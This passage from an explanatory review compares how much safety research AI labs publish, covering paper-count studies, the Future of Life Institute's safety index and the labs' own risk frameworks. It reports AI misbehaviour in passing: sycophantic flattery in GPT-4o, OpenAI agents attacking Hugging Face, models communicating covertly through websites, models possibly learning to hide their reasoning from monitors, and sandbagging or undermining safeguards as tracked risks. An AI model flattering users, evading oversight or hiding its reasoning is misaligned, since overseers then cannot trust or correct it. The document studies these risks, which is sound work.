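| Medicine | hospital, clinician | 9 | 53 | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation | disinformation, phishing, spam | 8 | 53 | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | finance, financial | 9 | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| Accuracy | hallucination, coding error | 24 | 28 | 16 | 8 |
| Disclosure | audit, model card | 7 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
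| Behaviour | sycophancy, persuasion, addictive, reward hacking | 6 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Commerce | advertisement, hiring | 5 | 16 | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | copyright law, data attribution | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers give totals of 67 company papers (4 per cent of the companies' output) and 217 university papers (6 per cent of the universities' output). The rows add up to slightly more, probably because a few papers matched two searches. The researchers conclude that companies "severely neglect" the risks that appear once people use a product.

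The rates are more mixed. Companies wrote proportionately less than universities about medicine, misinformation and finance, but about twice as much about accuracy, which includes the false statements known as hallucinations. The two groups were nearly level on the other four topics, including behaviour, where the count of six company papers looks worst for the companies. Researchers cited the companies' behavioural papers 581 times and the universities' 198 times.

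Six papers' worth of work on behaviour in five years is a small output for five of the richest AI companies. But six is a total of fractions, so the number of papers with at least one company author is probably higher. The search also covers both too much and too little. Its terms include reward hacking, a training fault that need not involve a customer, but not "companion" or "emotional reliance". Strauss and colleagues report that none of the papers dealt with addiction or with people forming relationships with AI, but the search would have missed a paper about relationships unless the paper also used one of the search terms.

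Some of the company work in this area is substantial, including three Anthropic papers on sycophancy that Strauss and colleagues describe. In one, Sharma and colleagues found that models tend to prefer a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a better answer, probably because the people who rate answers in training often do the same. Strauss and colleagues found less work on the safeguards around a model in a finished product. Only four papers in the whole database covered moderation or filtering, and two of those were about screening Google's advertisements.

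The 4 per cent is a share of all the companies' generative AI papers, not just their safety papers. The researchers' own summary for general readers, the AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), confuses the two when it states that 96 per cent of the companies' "safety" outputs were limited to concerns that arise before a product reaches the market. The keyword search can't support that claim, because it covered papers of every kind and many of those it found were not safety papers. Only 18 per cent of the finance papers and 38 per cent of the behavioural ones had the safety label. For example, a paper on training a model to answer questions about financial reports would match the finance search without studying any risk.

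The 96 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with another result in the working paper. The researchers used two language models to search the testing and evaluation papers for evidence of real-world use, such as user studies or live monitoring. The models classified between 15 and 35 per cent of the papers as dealing substantively with issues that arise after release, but left many unclassified.

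The eight topics have limited use as a check on the labs' stated priorities. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies rate persuasion, reward hacking and misinformation among the highest risks. They cite OpenAI's system card for its o1 model and a Google DeepMind study of dangerous capabilities, in which persuasion scored as a higher risk than hacking, self-reasoning or a model's ability to spread copies of itself. However, apart from phishing, the search terms don't cover the most common dangers in the frameworks, so a lab could publish many papers on biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research and still appear neglectful in this table.

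### Commercial motives, existential risk and other explanations

Strauss and colleagues give two reasons why the companies emphasize work before release. The first is commercial: companies' detailed records of how people use their models may reveal bias, leaks of private information or manipulation, and publishing such findings could reduce sales, attract regulators or help someone suing the company. The second is concern about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The researchers argue that people with this concern see the model itself as the source of danger, so they study the model and pay less attention to the products and businesses built around it. OpenAI's early work included studies of how to release models responsibly and what the company had learned from their misuse, but the researchers think its attention has since moved to existential risks and profitable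 applications.

The comparison with universities weakens the commercial explanation. Academics don't sell chatbots, yet only 6 per cent of their papers were on the high-risk topics, and they wrote about behaviour at almost the same rate as the companies. Strauss and colleagues argue that academics would study deployed products if they could see the data. Companies keep conversation logs, incident reports and internal test results to themselves, so outsiders rely on incidents reported in the press and a few released collections of chats. The researchers therefore propose giving verified academics access to limited samples of companies' records, with deeper access for accredited auditors and the fullest for regulators. If they are right, companies publish few papers on these topics because they are unwilling to, while universities publish few because they lack data. A count of papers can't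 test that, because it would be the same if both groups found other subjects more interesting.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in spring 2025 shows how people can disagree about motive even when they agree on the facts. After an update, users complained that the model flattered them and agreed with whatever they said. OpenAI's review found that some expert testers had felt something was wrong, but the company had relied on user trials, which had gone well. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The AI Disclosures Project treated the episode as an example of the neglect its researchers had measured. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, saw an honest technical mistake. He argued that OpenAI's culture favours giving users useful answers over keeping them engaged, even at some cost to its business. Strauss and his co-authors replied that even if he was right, competition for market share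 explained why OpenAI released the update so quickly despite conflicting test results.

OpenAI's review also mentioned research already under way on "mirroring and emotional reliance" that had not yet become part of its release process. At least one company was therefore studying a behavioural risk that the keyword search had found almost nobody writing about, so a lack of research interest at OpenAI does not fully explain what went wrong.

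The claim about existential risk is even harder to test. Alignment research may appeal to someone worried about human extinction, but it also makes chatbots more pleasant to use and easier to sell, so a company driven entirely by profit and one driven entirely by fear of catastrophe could both publish many alignment papers. Research done before release can also address harm that occurs afterward. If Sharma and colleagues are right that human ratings encourage flattery, a developer can reduce the problem by changing how it trains the model, and a paper on how to do that would count as pre-release alignment research.

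### A count based on titles alone

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a short analysis published in January, Finke (2026) focused on how the share of safety research changed at each company, which Strauss and colleagues did not chart. He wanted to test a ranking that he thought was common among people who work on AI safety, in which Anthropic devotes the most resources to safety and Google DeepMind and OpenAI tie for second. He made clear that he thinks the share should be very high.

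Finke wrote a program to collect the titles and dates of 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He gave each title to Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, and asked how likely it was that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. He then rounded the safety probability to yes or no, so a title rated 45 per cent safety, 30 per cent capabilities and 25 per cent other would count as non-safety, even though safety was its most likely subject. For each company, he fitted a line of joined straight segments to the yes-or-no results to estimate how the share of safety publications changed over time.

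The estimated share fell steadily at Anthropic, rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind. Finke called Anthropic's decline the biggest surprise. He concluded that the company's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone judging only current output might rank Anthropic and OpenAI equally. He plotted the shares as curves but gave no percentages in the text. When he posted the analysis on LessWrong, he added that the confidence intervals, which show the range of shares compatible with the data, overlapped or almost overlapped.

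The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying two posts from one year could move that year's share by about 33 percentage points. Titles are also weak evidence. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, for example, doesn't mention safety in its title, and a model with no other information about the series might put it in any of the three groups.

A lab's safety share can also fall while it publishes just as much safety research. Suppose it publishes ten safety posts and five others in one year, then ten safety posts and twenty others the next. Its safety share drops from 67 to 33 per cent. Finke recognised that something like this might have happened at Anthropic, where the teams that build products such as Claude Code, its programming tool, may have started publishing more.

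A LessWrong reader pointed out that Finke's program had not searched Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place the company publishes many of its safety posts. The reader used Claude to list the missing posts. Finke accepted the point, said he would probably have to make a second version, and published Gemini's classifications so that others could check them. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing to the alignment blog over the years, that alone could produce the downward trend. Until someone adds those posts, his data are weak evidence that Anthropic's interest in safety has declined.

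That omission doesn't undermine the rise at OpenAI, since counting its separate blog for early-stage safety work would only have made the rise larger. Finke thought OpenAI set a higher bar for its posts than Anthropic did. He also noted that critics consider some of OpenAI's alignment work derivative of Anthropic's, but he considered the increase in quantity a rational response to more powerful models.

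Google DeepMind's results are the hardest of the three to interpret. Finke expected an index of papers to be a better guide than a company blog to how researchers spend their time, because each blog post is partly publicity. He also said that safety researchers he knew at Google DeepMind had reported difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. Another reader objected that Google DeepMind does far more scientific work unrelated to chatbots than the other two companies, and can publish it freely. Those papers make safety look like a smaller part of its research, regardless of how much the company spends on the safety of its main models.

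Finke thought the biggest fault of his analysis was that it counted every item equally, whether a long paper or a brief post. He suggested using preprints and perhaps weighting them by the number of authors. He called the Future of Life Institute's index a much better version of his analysis, and the institute still ranked Anthropic first in July 2026.

The reader who raised the point about Google DeepMind's science also thought that public sources could not settle the question at all, because labs rarely publish research that improves their best models. Better weights would not correct for this. Finke had assumed that successful results would become public after six months or so. The reader replied that labs vary, but that many are good about publishing commercially useful safety work while keeping most capabilities research to themselves. Suppose a lab runs 20 safety projects and 80 capabilities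 projects, and publishes 15 of the safety projects and 5 of the others. Safety would make up 75 per cent of its published projects but only 20 per cent of all its projects. The 15 per cent that Strauss and colleagues found for the five companies could be distorted in the same way, and outsiders cannot estimate by how much from the companies' papers.

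## How do lab scorecards grade safety research?

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index asks experts to judge whether labs publish enough safety research, which paper counts alone can't show. In the Summer 2026 edition, seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff counted each company's publications for one indicator, "Technical AI Safety Research". The reviewers saw these counts but graded only whole domains, so the index has no separate grade for research.

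Other outside projects overlap with the index. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, rates labs' safety frameworks, not their research. The yearly "Shallow review of technical AI safety" lists labs' research agendas. The institute took its list of publications from AI Lab Watch, a website run by Stein-Perlman that tracks how leading companies try to prevent catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

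The Future of Life Institute published the first index in November 2024 and later editions in July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. It calls the index biannual, but it had not released a Winter 2026 edition by October 2026.

### What counts as research

The indicator covers publications that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment. Research on mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, unlearning, model organisms and tests for dangerous capabilities qualifies. Code, data, model weights and other substantial releases also count, although companies nearly always publish these with a paper. Papers on capabilities or hallucinations do not count, and neither do model cards, the institute's term for system cards.

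These rules are narrower than those of Strauss and colleagues, who included bias, privacy and ordinary performance testing. They also affect where a lab gets credit. If a lab publishes a test of its model's hacking ability as a paper, its research count goes up by one. A test described only in a system card isn't counted, but reviewers can still credit it under the Risk Assessment domain, which has its own indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations.

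Stein-Perlman last updated AI Lab Watch in September 2025, and his research list stops in July of that year. The institute's staff added publications up to 31 May 2026. They also did their own research on xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which his list did not cover. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers these totals:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 | Total |
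|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI produced 114 of the 127 publications, or 90 per cent. Anthropic's yearly count almost tripled between 2023 and 2025. Finke found that safety's share of Anthropic's publications fell, and both can be true if its other publications grew faster. Google DeepMind's count fell each year until 2025, then reached seven in the first five months of 2026. With numbers this small, a few borderline papers could change either trend.

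The four zeros depend entirely on searches by the institute's staff. Z.ai's zero looks odd because the institute also credits the company with proactive safety research built into its products. Perhaps Z.ai never wrote up that work as a paper, or the work concerned everyday harms rather than extreme risks.

The scope and exclusions were the same in the Winter 2025 edition, for which staff collected publications up to 8 November 2025. The total for all the companies was 91 in that edition and rose by 36 in the next, but only 24 publications date from 2026. If the staff removed nothing from the older list, the other 12, a third of the increase, either came out in the last weeks of 2025 or were earlier papers that the staff had missed or left out.

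### From a list of papers to a letter

The institute's staff first write a grading sheet for each domain. The sheet explains what each indicator covers, why it matters and what the staff found about each company. The institute draws on company documents, research papers, journalism and a survey of the companies, five of which replied in 2026. It sent the finished sheets to the reviewers on 3 June.

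Each reviewer then gives every company one letter grade for each domain in their area of expertise, and may add short comments explaining the grades. The institute sets no weights for the indicators, so reviewers can decide which matter most. The institute turns the letters into numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, and averages them to get each company's score in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

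Research belongs to the Existential Safety domain, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The domain's other three indicators are the company's strategy for these risks, its monitoring and control of models used inside the company, and its support for outside safety researchers. If a reviewer weighted all four equally, research would make up a quarter of the domain score and one twenty-fourth, or about 4 per cent, of the overall score. Improving its research from an F to an A would then raise a company's overall score by 0.17 points.

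Anthropic scored 2.66 overall and OpenAI 2.28. The institute names technical research among the reasons for Anthropic's lead, but the Existential Safety domain as a whole can explain little of that 0.38-point gap. Both companies received a D+ in the domain. The institute appears to round averages down to the nearest letter grade, so a D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7. The two companies therefore differed by less than 0.4 points in this domain, or less than 0.07 points overall. Most of Anthropic's lead came from other domains, such as Governance and Accountability, where it received a B and OpenAI a C.

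Rounding down also explains a change in OpenAI's overall grade. Its score fell only slightly between the last two editions, from 2.31 to 2.28, but that put it below the boundary for a C+. The institute's table gives it a C, although the text under the table still says C+. Axios reported the C in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Readers who see only the letter may think OpenAI's safety practices got noticeably worse.

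### Why the leaders in research got a D+

The Existential Safety scale mainly rates a company's strategy. An A requires a comprehensive strategy with quantitative safeguards and research plans for keeping AI under control. A D means the company's plans are vague or incomplete and there is little evidence of technical rigour. An F means the company has no credible strategy or is adding to the risk of catastrophe. The scale doesn't set a number of papers for any grade.

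The Future of Life Institute's staff found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind for ensuring that the company could control or align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. They also found that none of the nine companies had published a plan with numerical limits on the risk of losing control. These gaps make it hard for a company to get an A, however much research it publishes.

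Research agendas are only part of the evidence for the strategy indicator. The staff described Google DeepMind's 2025 technical agenda and its interpretability team's later decision to stop trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and work on narrower problems where it can measure progress. For Anthropic, the staff cited an essay in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal of having tools by 2027 that reliably detect most problems in a model. The institute noted whether each document came from a company's leaders or its safety researchers. An agenda by researchers may be rigorous, but it does not commit the company to stop work if the research fails.

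The staff also recorded that companies had weakened their commitments to stop, a change that more safety papers would not reverse. In its first safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling if it could not meet its own safety standards. The current version makes a delay depend partly on whether the company believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that strict measures by one of them could be counterproductive. Google DeepMind said in the first version of its framework that it would put deployment or development on hold in some circumstances. In the second version it said it might, and in the third it made no such commitment. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

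Research counts toward the monitoring indicator only if the company says how it uses or plans to use that research, so a paper on catching a deceptive model does not qualify by itself. OpenAI does better here because it has described a system it uses on its own coding agents. Another AI model reviews everything an agent does, including its written reasoning, and alerts the company if an action seems to conflict with the user's intentions or the company's security rules.

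If a reviewer gave a lab an A for research, a C for supporting outside researchers and an F for both strategy and monitoring, equal weights would produce an average of 1.5, a D+. Giving research as much weight as the other three indicators combined would raise the average to 2.33, a C+. The institute doesn't ask reviewers to grade indicators one by one, so nobody outside the panel knows whether any of them used either weighting.

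The results from the last two editions suggest that research raised the three leading labs out of the F range but had less effect beyond that:

| Company | Publications, Winter 2025 | Domain score, Winter 2025 | Publications, Summer 2026 | Domain grade, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 1.22 (D) | 46 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 1.15 (D) | 40 | D |
| OpenAI | 19 | 1.00 (D) | 28 | D+ |
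| Meta | 6 | 0.33 (F) | 9 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 2 | 0.00 (F) | 4 | F |
| xAI | 0 | 0.40 (F) | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0.33 (F) | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0.00 (F) | 0 | F |
| Mistral | Not assessed | Not assessed | 0 | F |

In Winter 2025, the top three companies' scores followed the same order as their publication counts. The Future of Life Institute said they did better than the rest largely because they published more safety research and had outlined broader frameworks for managing risk. In Summer 2026, it said they stood above the others only because of their research record and their support for outside researchers. But OpenAI, with 28 publications, received a higher grade than Google DeepMind, with 40. Grades didn't consistently follow publication counts in the lower half of the table either. In Winter 2025, xAI scored higher than Meta with no publications on the list, and Z.ai scored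 the same as Meta.

The changes in the top three grades are also too small to explain with confidence. The panel lost two members and gained one between the two editions. Anthropic's score of 1.22 in Winter 2025 was 0.08 below a D+. If all seven current reviewers graded this domain, one of them moving from a D to a C would raise their average by 0.14, enough for a D+. With fewer reviewers, the effect would be larger.

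### "Detection is not prevention"

Some of the reviewers' comments criticized the research itself. One reviewer argued that interpretability is inadequate as a company's main technical safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Finding a dangerous tendency inside a model does not remove it. The reviewer added that interpretability deals with most problems but not all, which may refer to Amodei's goal for 2027, and that it focuses on what happens inside the model and ignores how people use it.

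This matters for Anthropic in particular because it wrote most of the interpretability papers in the 2024 hand count. A reviewer who accepted the argument could give Anthropic little credit for a long list of papers. The institute advises Anthropic, among other things, to treat prevention as seriously as interpretability and detection. The institute presents doubts about the main research approaches as a conclusion of the index in its summary of findings, but attributes them to one reviewer in its fuller account. It does not report how many other reviewers agreed.

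Whether detection prevents harm depends on what happens next. If a monitor alerts staff after an AI agent has deleted a database, the alert comes too late to stop that deletion, though it might prevent another. If the monitor could hold the command until a person approved it, the same detection would prevent the damage. OpenAI's framework lists this kind of human approval as a possible safeguard. The reviewer's slogan is a fair warning to a lab that publishes ways of finding problems without saying what it will do about them. It is a weaker argument against interpretability research, because a lab must find a fault before it can correct it.

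In another comment, a reviewer argued that some of the largest harms so far, including cyberattacks and suicides linked to chatbots, happened because alignment was arguably working too well. The models agreed with vulnerable people or obeyed malicious ones. This is true if alignment means doing what the user wants. If it means doing what the developer intends, a chatbot that encourages a suicidal user is badly misaligned, and research on sycophancy is an attempt to fix that. The two definitions lead to different judgements of the same papers.

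The institute also reports scepticism about monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The objection is that companies treat this text as an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, which it may not be. OpenAI and Z.ai told the institute that developers should be careful about training models on the content of their reasoning, because a model could learn to hide what it is doing. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally done some of this training with released models. It said it had fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor.

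### What the grades leave open

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI and makes grants, so it is not a neutral observer of the companies it assesses. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute referred to this statement as its own. A company can therefore lose credit for refusing to support its assessor's position. The indicator is in the Information Sharing domain, so it should not affect how reviewers judge research, but it does count towards the overall grade.

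The Future of Life Institute's main safeguard against bias is its review panel. It says it chose the reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they alone decide the grades. That prevents the institute's staff from marking down a company they dislike. However, the institute chooses the reviewers and the indicators, and its staff compile the evidence. It acknowledges that the reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgements. At least one has strong public views on AI risk. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who initiated a well-known public statement on the subject, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published with the grades. Someone who considers human extinction from AI very unlikely has good reason to give the Existential Safety grades less weight. The publication counts are easier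 to check because the institute links to the full list.

The institute treats publications as a sign of meaningful investment in safety, but its count leaves out unpublished research. It says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume their official reports are true. Its survey and its use of journalism help with some subjects, but the survey is voluntary, and xAI returned it for the Winter 2025 edition but not for the Summer 2026 one. The institute chose indicators for which it could find meaningful differences between companies, which favours activities that leave a public record, such as writing papers.

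Reviewers' freedom to set their own grading weights is harder to assess, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The institute defends this freedom as letting experts emphasise what they consider most important, but admits that it conflicts with consistency. In the Winter 2025 edition, for example, the staff listed companies that had released their model weights under support for outside research, because outsiders can use the weights to study a model. Two reviewers worried that releasing the weights of the most advanced models might do more harm than good, so a company could gain credit from one reviewer and lose it with another for the same decision. In Summer 2026, the staff also listed mentoring, funding and privileged access to models, which gave reviewers more to consider but did not settle that disagreement.

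The institute could make the grades easier to interpret by asking reviewers to mark each indicator separately and publishing the average and range of those marks without naming the reviewers. Readers could then see whether the panel thought Anthropic's 46 publications were excellent work whose grade was lowered by a weak strategy, or mediocre work that still put it ahead of companies that had published very little.

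## Which risks named by the labs have few published papers?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish their own lists of dangers, so an outsider can try to look for published work on each one. Neither the paper counts nor the AI Safety Index does this.

In a sample of their work from 2025 and 2026, all three labs published research on weapons, cyberattacks and misalignment. They published less on harmful manipulation, which only Google DeepMind still lists as a severe risk, and on harm from many AI systems interacting, for which none of the three has set a capability threshold. The labs publish more about how close their models are to automating AI research than about how to make that automation safe.

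### What each lab lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds:

- known chemical or biological weapons, where a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage;
- novel chemical or biological weapons, where a model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit;
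- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, where people rely heavily on a model that could plausibly commit sabotage and so raise the odds of a later global catastrophe;
- automated research and development, where a model could do or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy and AI itself.

Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for cyberattack or manipulation. The company says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and societal impacts research deal with other concerns. It has revised the policy four times since rewriting it in February 2026, and three of those revisions reworded a threshold. A test designed for the February wording may not show whether a model has crossed the threshold as worded in July.

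Anthropic's research aims are older and look quite different. In Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, published in March 2023, the company explained why it expected rapid progress and described six areas of research:

- mechanistic interpretability;
- scalable oversight;
- process-oriented learning, which rewards a model for following a sound procedure instead of for reaching a result;
- understanding generalisation, or tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data;
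- testing for dangerous failure modes, such as deception, by producing them deliberately in small models;
- societal impacts and evaluations.

Five of Anthropic's six research aims concern how models learn, reason or go wrong, and none concerns weapons. Anthropic could therefore publish heavily on every aim and still have few papers on two of the four thresholds in its policy. The company would look better judged by its research aims than by its policy.

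In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company separates the risks it tracks from those it is still studying. It tracks a capability only if it can describe a plausible route to severe harm, measure the ability involved, and show that the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories qualify: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI puts five others in what it calls Research Categories:

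- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, or behaving differently in safety tests from how the model behaves in real use;
- autonomous replication and adaptation, which includes resisting shutdown and acquiring resources;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

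For the Research Categories, OpenAI promises to develop its account of the threat, improve its measurements, and share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible". That is close to a promise to publish research, but "where feasible" lets the company publish none.

This version of the Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a replacement was coming. In that breach, OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was still applying the existing thresholds when it classified its Astra model on 1 September. A separate document OpenAI (2026) published in May explains how the company's practices fit new laws and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

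Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, now at version 3.1 (17 April 2026), has one section on misuse, which covers chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and harmful manipulation. Another section covers AI research and misalignment. For each danger the company sets Critical Capability Levels, which the framework describes as the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. In April the company also added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains (Google DeepMind, 2025). The lab's 2025 research agenda, by Shah and colleagues, uses broader headings and sets aside two of them, mistakes and structural risks.

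### One row, worked through: automated AI research

All three labs treat the automation of AI research as a severe risk. OpenAI's reason is that new abilities and dangers could appear faster than its oversight could catch them.

An outsider who counts only papers would find one relevant paper from OpenAI in the sample. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce 20 recent machine-learning papers, writing all the code themselves. The best agent scored about 21 per cent on the researchers' marking scheme in April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The sample has no equivalent paper from Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so the outsider would record a gap at two of the three labs.

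If system cards count as published output, the gap in work on models' skill at AI research closes, because all three labs now measure it. Google DeepMind released a safety-framework report with its Gemini 3 Pro model in November 2025, including a section on this skill. Anthropic also tests for it, and announced in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the AI research threshold then in force (Anthropic, 2026). It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

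The entries still measure different things, and they don't measure exactly what the thresholds describe. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example of a doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so the effective scale of AI training grows ninefold. At double speed, two years' growth happens in one, so the scale grows 81-fold (9 × 9).

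OpenAI's Critical threshold also has two tests. One is a research agent better than any human scientist. The other is a full generation of model improvement at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months, compared with Anthropic's doubling of its own baseline. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is a model whose effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

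A score on reproducing papers can't settle any of these, because it measures what an agent can do on a set task, not how fast the whole field is moving. Anthropic said in July that it would not consider its threshold crossed if AI tools sped up research but other factors slowed it enough to keep the overall pace constant. It also conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

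A stricter outsider might accept only work that makes automated research safer. No papers in the sample fit that description alone, but much of the misalignment research would help, since Anthropic wants evidence at this threshold that its models don't have dangerous goals. The row would be filled at all three labs if those papers could have a second label, and empty if each paper could have only one. The same papers could therefore show zero, two or three gaps, depending on rules the outsider chose before reading them.

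### The other five risks

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic method meant to stop a chatbot from giving out information about biological and chemical weapons. Separate models screen what users ask and what the chatbot answers. They are trained on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat an early version, and none found a single technique that drew out most of the forbidden information in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. The screens are now part of Anthropic's required protections.

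Anthropic later built an automated system to attack such screens, aiming to match or beat the combined results of its bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find ways through. The bounties ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026. When Anthropic set the target, it called this a research problem whose progress might be hard to predict. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* recorded in October that the target had been met, ahead of the January 2027 deadline. Because the result appeared as an update to an old goal on a progress page, a count of papers would not include it.

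OpenAI's example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), measures how capable a malicious user might make a model in biology and cybersecurity once its weights are public. The researchers took a model whose weights OpenAI was releasing and trained it to be as capable as possible in both areas. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both. Google DeepMind's entry is the weapons section of its Gemini 3 Pro report. A lab may have good reasons to keep results about weapons private, so a lack of published papers is especially hard to interpret in this row.

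For Google DeepMind's paper on cyberattack, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, worked out which stages of an attack AI could make cheaper, and built 50 test challenges based on those findings. OpenAI published its main recent measurement in a company post, *Path to Astra*, which announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

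Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it has published cyber measurements. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for vetted security professionals, because its ordinary models block most cyber work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten simulated multi-stage operations. The safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for the lowest tier of vetted users blocked 46, and the model completed the other four. Those for the middle tier, which covers authorised attack testing, blocked none, and the model completed 34. Ten operations are a small sample, but the results give a rough idea of the model's ability and how much the safeguards restrict it.

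Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, defining it as the misuse of a model's manipulative powers to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. According to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*, three of the lab's leaders said the new category put into practice their earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people. A company representative told Axios that the lab had a new suite of tests, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). The Gemini 3 Pro report also has a section on manipulation.

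OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and now relies on its usage rules and on investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, as saying that the company "appears to be shifting its approach". OpenAI was also studying emotional reliance on chatbots at about that time, but that is a different risk, because a user can come to depend on a chatbot without anyone trying to manipulate them.

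Anthropic's closest work falls under its 2023 aim of studying societal impacts. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, and found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand. This harm also differs from the one Google DeepMind defines, because it can occur without anyone misusing the model.

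Misalignment has the most published work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes about 60 pages to it before the appendix. Those pages contain a chain of argued claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and Claude's own review of the assessment. OpenAI began publishing accounts of its models' misbehaviour in September 2026, starting with six cases. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could evade oversight and found no concerning ability in the models of the time.

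Harm from many systems or institutions interacting is the least settled category. Google DeepMind's example is a proposal rather than an experiment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that human-level general ability might first emerge from groups of cooperating agents, and suggests confining such agents to controlled markets with their own rules. OpenAI's examples are accidental. Some of the six cases it disclosed involved models using software repositories or websites to communicate and share information, according to The Business Times (*OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*). OpenAI warned that the cases don't show how often such things happen.

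The table below collects these examples. They are only a sample, so "none in sample" doesn't show that a lab has published nothing. "Method" means a way of reducing the danger, "measurement" means a test or data on its size, and "card only" means a section of a system card or a similar report on a single model.

| Named risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
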